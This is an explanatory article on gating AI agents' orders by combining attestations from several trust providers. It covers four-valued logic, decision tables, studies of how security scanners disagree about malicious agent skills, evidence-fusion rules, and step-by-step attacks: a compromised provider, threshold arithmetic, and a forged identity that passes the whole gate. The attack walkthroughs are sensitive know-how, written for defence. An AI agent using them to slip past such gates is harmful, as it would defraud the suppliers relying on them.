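Belnap's four-valued logic uses the values true, false, both and neither, so it can distinguish conflicting answers from missing ones. *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control* (2007) applied these values to access control as grant, deny, conflict and unspecified, partly to combine policies written by different organisations. Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, developed this into a policy language called PBel, which can also merge the outputs of separate access-control systems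 while they run.

The logic has a different operation for each of the supplier's two tasks. For several answers to one question, it can pool the evidence:

| Provider C | Provider D | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No answer | Yes |
| Yes | No | Conflict |
| No answer | No answer | No answer |

For different questions, it uses a form of AND. A "no" on any question gives "no", and a "yes" leaves the other answer unchanged. Surprisingly, a conflict on one question and no answer on another also give "no", as the conjunction table in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) shows. This is cautious, but the supplier's records would then show a refusal that no provider had recommended. Storing the answer to each question separately avoids this. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) similarly reports separate verdicts on whether an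 action was authorised and whether the hardware passed its check.

Even four values may be too few. *The Logic of XACML* (2011) notes that Belnap's logic has a value for conflict but none for an error. A provider with no record of the agent and a provider whose server is down would both be recorded as "no answer", although trying again in a minute helps only when the server is down.

Several recent designs for AI agents use fewer outcomes. In *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), missing evidence and an unresolved conflict between attestations both give "indeterminate". *FinVerify* (2026) accepts a financial agent's claim only if every required check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. A negative result from a learned model leads to abstention, not rejection.

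*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction with four values taken from RV-LTL, an earlier logic for checking programs as they run: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. Unlike RV-LTL, the paper uses "presumably" to mean that the judgment came from a heuristic. By this standard, an order above the buyer's spending limit is a violation, while a low trust score indicates only a presumed violation, so the supplier has good reason to handle the two differently.

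### Rules that added policies can only tighten

A supplier that accepts policies from several parties may worry that one of them will quietly loosen its gate. Some systems rule this out by design. If A is the set of requests accepted before someone adds a policy and A′ is the set accepted afterwards, they guarantee that

A′ ⊆ A

Whether a gate has this property depends on its combination rule. Adding a provider can only tighten an AND gate and can only loosen an OR gate. It also loosens a k-of-n rule if k stays the same. With the error rates above, going from 2-of-3 to 2-of-4 raises false acceptances from 2.8% to 5.2%. A new score can move a weighted average in either direction.

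KYA applies the idea to the weights in its risk score, where a higher weight is stricter. The platform sets a default weight, and each customer may raise it but not lower it. In Quadri's example, the default weight for personal data is 12 and a customer has raised it to 30. Outside parties can also send signed recommendations to change a weight. KYA checks the signature, the expiry date and whether the change would lower the weight. By default, a person at the customer's company must then approve the change.

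According to Quadri, someone who steals the key for signing recommendations could make the system too strict but could not push a weight below the platform's default. However, he describes this limit in two ways. In one passage the software rejects customer settings below the default, and in another it rejects any recommendation that would lower the current weight. Suppose the default is 12 and a recommendation would lower the customer's weight from 30 to 20. The second rule would reject it, but the first would let it through, and the person who approves recommendations would have to catch it.

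The Agent Passport System applies the same principle to an agent's authority. In the March version of his draft, which has since expired, Pidlisnyi describes authority along seven dimensions: scope, spending, depth of delegation, time, reputation, values and whether actions can be reversed. Together they form a lattice, a mathematical structure in which, for any two sets of limits, there is a loosest set that is still at least as strict as both. When one agent delegates to another, the new authority must be no greater than the old one in every dimension:

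authority(delegate) ≤ authority(delegator)

The same structure can combine limits from two sources by taking the stricter value in each dimension. For three of the seven, this might look as follows:

| Source | Allowed actions | Spending limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's mandate | Search, order | 10,000 dollars | 1 hour |
| Platform's policy | Order, cancel | 5,000 dollars | 24 hours |
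| Combined | Order | 5,000 dollars | 1 hour |

Neither source is stricter overall, but the combination is at least as strict as both.

These rules protect against an added policy that is too generous. They do not correct a starting policy that is too generous, and in KYA the platform's administrators can still lower the default. They also do not limit how strict a policy can be, so a faulty or malicious one could block every order. The rules have no effect on actions that bypass the gate. Pidlisnyi writes that the strongest guarantees hold only if every privileged action goes through a gateway, and that otherwise they depend on the agent's cooperation.

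### The supplier's complete gate

The supplier can now combine AND with a 2-of-3 rule. Provider A must confirm the agent's identity, provider B must confirm its permission, and at least two of providers C, D and E must approve its past conduct. Any attestation that fails the earlier checks of its signature, age or subject counts as no answer.

Provider C's score is favourable from 70 and provider D's from 80, because the calibration table put the groups above those limits below the 15% break-even rate. Suppose that provider E's limit turns out to be 60. The supplier then summarises the agent's record as follows:

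- Good, if at least two scores are favourable and no provider has flagged the agent.
- Bad, if at least two providers give unfavourable answers, with a flag counting as unfavourable.
- Unclear, in all other cases.

In the decision table, the first row that fits applies.

| Row | Identity | Permission | Record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | Any | Any | Refuse |
| 2 | Any | Denied | Any | Refuse |
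| 3 | Any | Any | Bad | Refuse |
| 4 | No answer | Any | Any | Hold the order and ask again, then refuse |
| 5 | Any | No answer | Any | Hold the order and ask again, then refuse |
| 6 | Passed | Permitted | Unclear | Refer to a person |
| 7 | Passed | Permitted | Good | Accept |

The table covers all 27 combinations of answers and accepts only one. The same answers always lead to the same row, so an auditor with the saved attestations could repeat the decision. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes this kind of check for facts attested by institutions, using a fixed policy and a log that reveals later changes.

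A few orders show how the table works:

| Situation | Row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission are fine, C gives 82, D gives 85, and E is down | 7 | The goods ship, because two favourable scores are enough |
| The scores are excellent, but the buyer's limit is 500 dollars | 2 | The supplier refuses |
| Identity and permission are fine, but no provider has a record of the agent | 6 | A person decides |
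| Identity and permission are fine, C gives 82, D gives 75, and E is down | 6 | A person decides, because the two available scores disagree |
| All three scores are favourable, but E has flagged the agent | 6 | A person decides |

The last case is more lenient than the supplier's earlier rule for APS, which was to refuse every flagged agent. APS was then its only source, so it had nothing to weigh against a flag. Now that it has two other records, a person can ask what the flag was for, but a single flag still prevents automatic acceptance.

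Row 3 is stricter than *FinVerify*'s approach, since trust scores usually come from heuristics and don't prove anything. But the supplier has limited staff, and someone reviewing an agent with two bad records would rarely learn enough to approve it.

Gloo's Forge also has a "hold" outcome, besides pass and block, for actions that need approval. It gives a reason for each decision and, when it has exact figures, suggests what would have to change. A note such as "D gave 75, required 80" would help the supplier's staff, but the supplier should be more careful about sending it to an unknown agent, which could learn from it exactly how good a record it needs to fake.

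Row 6 will probably produce steady work, mostly from new agents. If 100 out of 1,000 orders come from agents with no record and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take almost 17 hours. The supplier can reduce this by letting new agents pay in advance, so that a person has to review only those whose buyers want credit.

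## When providers disagree

The supplier's decision table sends an order to a person when the providers of trust scores disagree about an agent. How much work that creates, and what the person should look for, depends on how often providers disagree and why. Nobody seems to have measured this for signed trust scores. The best figures are for agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular task. Several security scanners often check the same skill, and some registries publish all the results. For example, skills.sh shows audits by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk side by side.

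The percentages for skills don't carry over to agents' trust scores. A skill has no buyer, wallet or payment record, and a scanner can read every file in it, while a provider that scores an agent sees only part of the agent's conduct. Disagreements among skill scanners and among trust score providers can still have the same causes.

### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

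| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines, and the reputation of web addresses | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | What the instructions and declared capabilities would let an agent do, judged partly by a language model | 48.7% |

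Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by exactly one, and only 468 were flagged by all three.

Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two scanners agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The highest value for any pair was 0.082, for static analysis and SkillSpector. Those two gave the same answer on 55.1% of skills. Two scanners that flagged skills at random, but at the same rates, would have agreed on 51.1%, so

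κ = (0.551 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.082

This makes the two scanners seem to disagree more than they do. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but it also flagged almost 30,000 others. Because the two scanners flag skills at such different rates, κ could not have exceeded 0.14 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged, so much of the disagreement arises because it raises far more warnings than the other two scanners.

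### Three gates for the same skills

A registry could refuse a skill if any of the three scanners flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. The published tables contain enough data to calculate how each rule would have worked. They also give ClawHub's own verdicts, which were "clean" for 41,743 skills, "suspicious" for 25,504 and "malicious" for 206.

| Refuse a skill if | All skills accepted | "Clean" skills accepted | "Malicious" skills accepted |
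|---|---|---|---|
| Any scanner flags it | 47.2% | 63.4% | 24.3% |
| At least two scanners flag it | 90.4% | 96–97% | 83–90% |
| All three scanners flag it | 99.3% | At least 98.9% | At least 93.2% |
| VirusTotal flags it | 92.3% | 95.6% | 27.2% |

Two rows contain ranges or limits because the tables don't break down combinations of flags by verdict. Of the 206 malicious skills, 156 received at least one flag. Together they received 190 flags, which is 34 more than one each. If no skill had three flags, 34 skills had two. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the malicious skills, so at most 14 had three flags. If all 14 did, 20 skills had two or more.

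The gate that requires two flags stops 9.6% of all skills but only 20 to 34 of the 206 malicious ones. The gate that requires three stops 0.69% of all skills. These gates miss most of the malicious skills because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious skills, often because of code in the bundled files, which SkillSpector mostly doesn't examine. When a second flag is required, a malicious skill that one scanner flagged can pass because the others didn't check the part that contains the problem.

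If the registry refuses every skill that any provider flags, it stops 156 malicious skills, six more than with VirusTotal alone. It also refuses 15,273 clean skills, 13,426 more than the 1,847 it would refuse with VirusTotal alone. That might still be worthwhile if the registry also wanted to keep out suspicious skills, since SkillSpector flagged 75% of those.

These figures are weak evidence of how many dangerous skills each gate would stop. An OpenAI model produced 99.6% of ClawHub's verdicts, and its review took the scanners' results into account, so VirusTotal may look good partly because the model relied on its results. Koc and colleagues also count a missing, failed or out-of-date result as unflagged, which makes the first gate in the table a veto rather than an AND gate. VirusTotal had no usable result for 1,813 skills (2.7%), and a gate that fails closed would refuse all of them.

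### Comparing scanners with human reviewers

Measuring the scanners' accuracy requires judging skills without relying on them. Xiong and Zhang did this in *After the Party* (September 2026) for three scanners that ClawHub runs: VirusTotal, a static analyser, and a scanner based on a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged.

Xiong and Zhang could match only 276 of those skills to archived files that were identical to the listed version. Two experienced reviewers independently judged a sample of 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they differed. They decided that 69 deserved a flag. Weighted to represent all 276 skills, the results were:

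| Gate | Skills missed, out of those that deserved a flag | Skills flagged, out of those that did not | Flags that the reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 38.9% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analyser | 78.3% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 74.9% | 15.5% | 50.7% |
| Any of the three (calculated) | About 35% | About 31% | About 57% |

The last row follows from the published rates, which imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. Of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, 24.16%, or about 37, deserved one. Refusing every skill that any scanner flagged would therefore miss about 37 of the 107, or 35%. Compared with using the language-model scanner alone, this rule would miss slightly fewer bad skills and refuse many more acceptable ones. If the scanners' misses were independent, it would miss only 23%, so the scanners probably tend to miss some of the same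 kinds of bad skills.

VirusTotal caught 73% of the skills that ClawHub called malicious but only 25% of those that the reviewers would have flagged. The two figures come from different samples and use different criteria. The reviewers flagged any definite concern that a person should examine, including threats to privacy or money, whereas VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware. Its score in the table is low partly because it was judged on concerns it isn't designed to detect.

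The margins of error are also wide because only 180 skills were reviewed. The language-model scanner's miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 47%. The results apply only to the 276 skills that had matching files, not to the whole registry.

### When scanners agree and are still wrong

Agreement between scanners does not prove that a skill is dangerous either. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills in March. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. The researchers then took 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own had rated as risky and compared them with the GitHub repositories that contained them. A skill that deletes files may look dangerous by itself but normal inside a project for cleaning disks.

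A language model read the skill, the project's description and up to three of its other files, and judged whether they fitted together. After this check, 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

That percentage is probably too low. A skill remained suspicious only if its repository also looked suspicious, so a malicious skill hidden in an ordinary project would not count. Two researchers examined 18 repositories by hand and found all of them harmless, but even if 15% of repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain none about one time in twenty. The check gives good reason to doubt the original flags, but it doesn't show that 99.48% of the skills were safe.

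Some disagreements are only about wording. In *Skill or Threat?* (November 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues sorted scanners' findings by the threat's mechanism, such as running code or abusing permissions. They compared four scanners on 386 skills from public registries, and three scanners on 317 skills from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills. When each mechanism was counted once per skill, 79.9% of the mechanisms in the first group and 82.4% in the second were reported by only one scanner.

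In one malicious skill, a command downloaded a script and ran it immediately. Cisco's scanner called this a "Supply Chain Attack", and another scanner, Caterpillar, put it under "Data Exfiltration". Gao and colleagues' scheme also placed the two findings under different mechanisms, although both concerned the same command. The percentages therefore include some findings that two scanners shared but described differently. The study has no accuracy figures, so a finding from only one scanner could be a real threat that the others missed or a false alarm.

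### What company ratings show about disagreement

Investors have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A company that one agency rates well on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters can get a poor rating from another. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

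To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much each category contributed to each agency's rating. They could then divide the divergence into three parts:

| Source of divergence | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying, another doesn't | 38% |
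| Weight | Both consider labour practices and lobbying, but one cares more about lobbying | 6% |

The shares depend partly on how the researchers matched the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the divergence to scope. They got consistent results when they used a second set of categories from an accounting standards body.

If this pattern also holds for trust scores, a supplier would gain little by requesting the providers' component scores and applying its own weights to them. That would address only the smallest source of disagreement, because the providers would still use different data and methods.

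One provider's component scores may also be less independent than they look. Berg and colleagues found a "rater effect", in which a company that an agency scored highly in one category tended to get high scores from it in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. If a provider marks an agent down on five components, the supplier shouldn't treat that as five separate warnings.

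Credit ratings agree much more closely, partly because they all concern a fairly clear outcome, the probability of default. Providers of trust scores could likewise say what they are predicting, such as whether a buyer will pay within 60 days. They don't all need to use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because that would make an imperfect measure permanent and let companies manipulate it.

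### Five causes and what to do about them

Differences in scope correspond to providers answering different questions, and differences in measurement mostly correspond to providers using different evidence. Trust scores can also disagree because they have different dates or thresholds, or because a provider is wrong. Comparing numerical ratings from the same year largely kept date and threshold differences out of the ESG study.

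| Cause | Example | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different question | One provider checks an agent's code, another its payment record | Keep the answers separate and require each one that matters for the order |
| Different evidence | One provider has seen unpaid invoices, another only prepaid purchases | Give more weight to the evidence that resembles the order |
| Different date | One provider signed on Monday, the agent cheated a customer on Tuesday, and another provider signed on Wednesday | Ask for a current attestation from both |
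| Different threshold | Both providers give 75, but one calls this "trusted" and the other requires 80 | Compare the scores with the supplier's own records of what happened |
| Error | A provider has recorded another agent's complaint against this one | Check the evidence, report the mistake and record how often the provider makes one |

Two providers can disagree and both be right if they assess different things. The skill `scald/granola` copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from the user's desktop. ClawHub judged it clean because it does this openly, while SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because of what it can access. Averaging the two would produce a moderate risk and hide both facts the user needs to know, that the skill is open about what it does and that it can read private notes.

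When the evidence differs, the supplier should ask what each provider could have seen. Two providers that have never handled an invoice should not outweigh one that has seen the agent's buyer fail to pay. More evidence can also clear an agent, as the repositories did for many flagged skills. A provider that knows the invoices went unpaid because the goods arrived broken has better evidence than one that knows only the payment dates.

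A later date is not enough reason to prefer one attestation over another. If a provider issues a score on Wednesday without knowing about the agent's fraud on Tuesday, the score will not reflect that fraud.

Providers can see the same risk and still give opposite answers because their thresholds differ. Gao and colleagues describe a skill that passed a secret access token to a script. Snyk rated the risk high and decided to block the skill. SkillSpector reported missing user warnings for a related operation, rated the risk medium and let the skill pass. Socket and Agent Trust Hub also passed the skill but had no corresponding finding, so they may have differed from Snyk because of different evidence rather than a different threshold.

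Switching to a stricter provider does not solve the threshold problem. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on 9,740 skills and found that trained models caught most malicious skills but also flagged many unfamiliar harmless ones. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious skills. The supplier therefore needs to know which kind of provider raised a flag to judge how much weight to give it.

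Error should usually be the last explanation to consider, because the other four are easier to check. A supplier that assumes error too early may ignore the one provider with relevant evidence.

### Working through one disagreement

Suppose provider C gives the agent 82, provider D gives it 75, and provider E is down. The earlier decision table refers this order to a person, who can proceed as follows:

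1. The reviewer checks the dates. C last updated its record a week ago, so the reviewer requests a new score and gets 82 again.
2. The reviewer looks up both scores in the supplier's calibration table. Of the orders in the same groups, 2% went badly for C and 20% for D. The two providers really do disagree about the risk.
3. The reviewer asks what evidence each provider used. C has seen the agent buy data files and pay in advance. D has seen it order goods on credit, with several invoices paid late.
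4. The supplier would be offering credit, so D's evidence is more relevant. The reviewer offers to ship the goods if the buyer pays first.

Averaging would have given a different result. The average risk is 11%, below the supplier's break-even rate of 15%, so it would have shipped on credit. With the earlier figures of 600 dollars earned on a good order and 3,400 lost on a bad one, the expected profits are:

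| If the risk is | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| 2%, as C's score implies | 520 dollars |
| 20%, as D's score implies | −200 dollars |
| 11%, the average | 160 dollars |

If C and D are equally likely to be right, shipping without further checks earns 160 dollars on average. If the reviewer could find out for certain which provider was right, the supplier would earn 520 dollars half the time and refuse the order the other half, for an average of 260. Investigating could therefore earn the supplier up to 100 dollars more, which easily pays for ten minutes of a reviewer's time. For a 50-dollar order, investigating probably wouldn't cover that cost.

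### Dempster-Shafer combination

A supplier that can't investigate every disagreement may prefer to combine the answers by formula. One option is Dempster-Shafer theory, in which each provider divides a total of 1, called mass, among the possible answers and can assign some of it to "don't know".

Suppose C assigns 0.8 to "reliable" and 0.2 to "don't know", while D assigns 0.6 to "unreliable" and 0.4 to "don't know". Dempster's rule first multiplies every pair of masses:

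| | D: unreliable (0.6) | D: don't know (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **C: reliable (0.8)** | Conflict, 0.48 | Reliable, 0.32 |
| **C: don't know (0.2)** | Unreliable, 0.12 | Don't know, 0.08 |

It then discards the conflict, K = 0.48, and divides the other results by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again. The combined answer is 0.62 for reliable, 0.23 for unreliable and 0.15 for "don't know". Written generally, with A, B and C as sets of possible answers, the rule is

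m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), over all pairs where B and C have exactly A in common

K = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all pairs where B and C have nothing in common

Almost half of the mass was in conflict, but the result does not show this. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, call the validity of dividing by 1 − K controversial. A well-known counterexample by Zadeh shows how this division can go wrong.

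Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumour. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The second gives a concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. As *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works out, the conflict is

K = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999

The only diagnosis on which the doctors overlap is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule therefore gives

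m(tumour) = 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, yet the rule makes it certain. The same could happen to a supplier trying to learn why an agent's orders keep failing. If C blames faulty software, D blames a stolen key, and each gives fraud by the buyer a 1% chance, the rule puts the chance of fraud by the buyer at 100%.

The arithmetic follows from what the doctors said. The first gave a concussion no chance at all and the second gave meningitis none, so if both are completely reliable, only the tumour remains. In practice, it is far more likely that one of them is wrong. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes several changes to the rule that allow for this. One treats conflict as "don't know". Another reduces each source's mass according to its reliability before combining. If the doctors are each considered 90% reliable,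 the results are:

| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Treat conflict as "don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Allow for 10% unreliability first | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

A 10% allowance for error is enough to reduce the combined result for the tumour from 100% to 1%. The reworked example in R Project's *Zadeh Example* also puts the tumour at about 1%, and the other two diagnoses at 49.5% each. This gives the supplier a strong reason never to treat a provider's answer as completely reliable.

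The supplier should also check K before using the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* mentions this precaution as a common reply to Zadeh. Zadeh and Ralescu go further and argue that some sources can't be combined at all, for example, when an answer from one source is incompatible with every answer from the other. This applies to the two doctors, because the second doctor's answers all rule out meningitis.

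When the only possible answers are "reliable" and "unreliable", the failure is less dramatic but easier to miss. If C gives "reliable" 0.99 and D gives "unreliable" 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on the opposite answer, the rule returns 0.5 for each answer. It returns the same result for two providers that each give both answers 0.5. The results differ only in K, which is 0.98 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

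### Subjective logic

Subjective logic records how much evidence lies behind a judgment. In the version that van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, use, an opinion about a yes-or-no question has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. If a provider has seen r good orders and s bad ones, then

b = r / (r + s + 2)

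d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The opinion also has a base rate a, the probability to assume without any evidence. The estimated probability that the agent is reliable is

P = b + a × u

With a base rate of 0.5, a new agent and an agent with a mixed record get the same estimate:

| Agent | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No orders yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 49 good orders and 49 bad | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

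As with AgentMesh's scores, a supplier that receives only P cannot tell the two agents apart. If it also receives u, it can offer the new agent a small trial order and refuse the other.

The right way to combine opinions depends on how the providers got their evidence. Van der Heijden and colleagues compare several methods using three sources, whose values of (b, d, u) are (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), with a base rate of 0.5.

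| Method | How it combines the opinions | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Adds up the evidence | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 |
| Averaging | Averages the evidence | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
| Weighted | Averages it, with more weight for confident sources | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| Belief constraint | Applies Dempster's rule | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.078 | 0.777 |

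If the supplier required a probability of at least 0.70, it would refuse this agent under averaging and accept it under the other three methods. The supplier should therefore choose the method before it sees the answers. Cumulative combination suits providers that watched different orders. Averaging is for observers who assessed the same evidence but may have interpreted it differently, according to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007). If C and D both saw the same 50 orders, adding their evidence would count each order twice and make the supplier too confident.

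The supplier can also allow for an unreliable provider by moving part of that provider's belief and disbelief into uncertainty. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) calls this trust discounting and uses it for people who label data with varying reliability. In its simplest form, an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) from a provider considered 50% reliable would become (0.4, 0.05, 0.55).

Providers can disagree and still produce a combined opinion with low uncertainty. Suppose C has seen 98 good orders and no bad ones, while D has seen 98 bad orders and no good ones. Each opinion has an uncertainty of 0.02. Cumulative combination gives b = 0.495, d = 0.495 and u = 0.010, so the uncertainty halves even though the providers contradict each other completely. *Subjective Logic Encodings* notes that uncertainty tends towards zero as one adds opinions. The supplier should therefore keep the original opinions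 and record their conflict separately. Here K is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, high enough to refer the order to a person.

Researchers have disputed parts of both theories for years. Van der Heijden and colleagues believe that later work has resolved the main objection to subjective logic, which concerned how to convert counts of evidence into opinions, but they still advise taking the criticisms seriously.

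The supplier's greater difficulty is getting the counts. Even if a trust score of 82 meant that 82% of orders went well, it could come from 9 good orders out of 11, with an uncertainty of 0.15, or 820 out of 1,000, with an uncertainty of 0.002. To use subjective logic properly, the supplier would need providers to sign the numbers of good and bad outcomes along with the score.

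## When a provider is compromised, or several rely on the same source

The methods for settling disagreements assume that each provider gives its honest opinion. But a dishonest employee, or a thief with a copy of a provider's private key, can sign anything. Providers can also make the same mistake without any attack, because they read the same data or use the same language model. Either way, the supplier has fewer independent opinions than attestations.

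### What an attacker can do with one provider

An attacker who controls provider C can sign a score of 95 for their own agent or flag a competitor's. The supplier or the competitor then loses money, and so will probably notice eventually.

Two other abuses are harder to notice. C could give the supplier a score of 85 for an agent and give a bank a score of 30 for the same agent that morning. The supplier and the bank would each see one valid signature. C could also change its method without telling anyone. For example, it could stop counting unpaid invoices but keep the same scale.

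InsumerAPI signs a dated version number for the list of checks in its wallet profiles, and tells readers not to compare profiles with different numbers. This identifies changes that a provider admits to, but a dishonest provider would change the checks and keep the same number. MolTrust publishes its formula and lets anyone list the endorsements and job records behind a score. The supplier could use these to recalculate the score and catch false arithmetic, but not false endorsements.

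The operator of MolTrust's registry uses a single key to sign trust scores, records of violations and lists of revoked credentials. A thief could use that key to raise a bad agent's score, record a false violation against a good agent, or make a revoked credential look valid. The registry also gives relying parties each agent's public key in an unsigned document. An intruder who can change the registry's responses could put their own key in an honest agent's document and show the altered version only to the supplier.

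The supplier can check a few facts without trusting the provider. InsumerAPI can attach a proof to many wallet balances on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The supplier checks the proof against a block header from a source it trusts, so even someone with InsumerAPI's signing key couldn't invent a balance. The proof reveals the exact balance. InsumerAPI doesn't offer such proofs for Bitcoin, Solana or entries in an agent registry, and nobody can offer one for a trust score.

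### How many providers an attacker needs

Suppose a gate accepts an agent if at least k of n providers are favourable, and an attacker controls c of them. To force an acceptance when every honest provider objects, the attacker must supply all k favourable answers, so

c ≥ k

To force a refusal when every honest provider is favourable, the attacker must leave fewer than k favourable answers. The honest providers supply n − c, so

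n − c ≤ k − 1, which means c ≥ n − k + 1

| Rule | Needed to force acceptance | Needed to force refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AND, 3 providers | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| OR, 3 providers | 1 | 3 |
| AND, 9 providers | 9 | 1 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of providers, making one attack harder makes the other easier. To withstand both attacks when f providers are compromised, the supplier needs at least 2f + 1 providers. Three are enough if one is compromised, and five are enough if two are.

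Under an AND gate, one compromised provider can block anyone but can't get anyone accepted by itself. It still weakens the gate. Once it approves everyone, the gate is only as strong as the remaining providers. With the earlier error rates, where each provider independently accepts 10% of bad agents and refuses 5% of good ones, the results are:

| Rule | Bad agents accepted, no compromise | Bad agents accepted, one provider approves everyone | Good agents refused, one provider refuses everyone |
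|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 19% | 9.8% |
| OR | 27.1% | 100% | 0.25% |

A provider that approves everyone badly weakens the 2-of-3 rule, because an attacker then needs only one of the other two to make a mistake. The attacker can also keep trying different agents until one gets through, so the real rate may be higher than 19%.

The supplier might not notice from its accounts that a provider has been compromised. Under the AND gate, a provider that approves everyone also stops refusing good customers, so if 2% of orders are still bad, profit per 1,000 orders rises from about $504,000 to $530,000. The losses come later, if fraudsters learn about the weakness.

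The supplier's complete gate requires approval from A for identity, from B for permission, and from two of C, D and E for past conduct. An attacker would need four providers to get an agent accepted if honest providers objected on every point. Most bad agents have only one problem, and the attacker has to hide only that one:

| Problem with the agent | Compromised providers needed |
|---|---|
| The buyer has not permitted the order | B |
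| The agent has a bad payment record | Two of C, D and E |

Either A or B alone can also block every order. Provider C can't, but it can send every order to a person for review by flagging every agent. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews would take about 167 hours. The supplier could limit the damage by setting an alarm for any provider that suddenly flags far more agents than usual.

Security also depends on who collects the providers' answers. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in November, examines systems in which several services each check one part of a machine. In one arrangement, a lead verifier sends out the evidence and combines the results. An attacker who controls this verifier, which the draft calls a single point of failure, can approve anything. In another, the services pass the results along a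 chain, and any compromised service can block, delay or manipulate the process.

Deshpande and colleagues recommend that each service sign its own result, so that the relying party can detect changes. With nine signed attestations, a compromised orchestrator could drop or delay some of them, but it couldn't turn a refusal into an approval. If the supplier accepted only the orchestrator's summary, compromising the orchestrator would be enough to admit anyone. Deshpande and colleagues assume, however, that nobody has stolen the signing keys.

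### How one false identity can satisfy the whole gate

The count of k providers assumes that each one judges the agent at the door. This fails if the supplier uses the identity proof to look up everything else. Suppose a fraudster's agent X has the key Kx, while an honest agent G has the key Kg, a generous spending limit and excellent scores. The fraudster has compromised provider A:

1. A signs a statement that Kx belongs to agent G.
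2. X answers the supplier's challenge with Kx, so it has proved possession of the key in the identity proof.
3. The supplier asks B about G's permission, and B truthfully answers that G's buyer allows the order.
4. The supplier asks C, D and E about G's record, and they truthfully give good scores.
5. Every condition in the gate passes, and the supplier ships the goods to the fraudster.

Only one provider lied, but six more trust scores wouldn't help, because all six would describe G. The same problem arises if an intruder changes the public key in MolTrust's registry.

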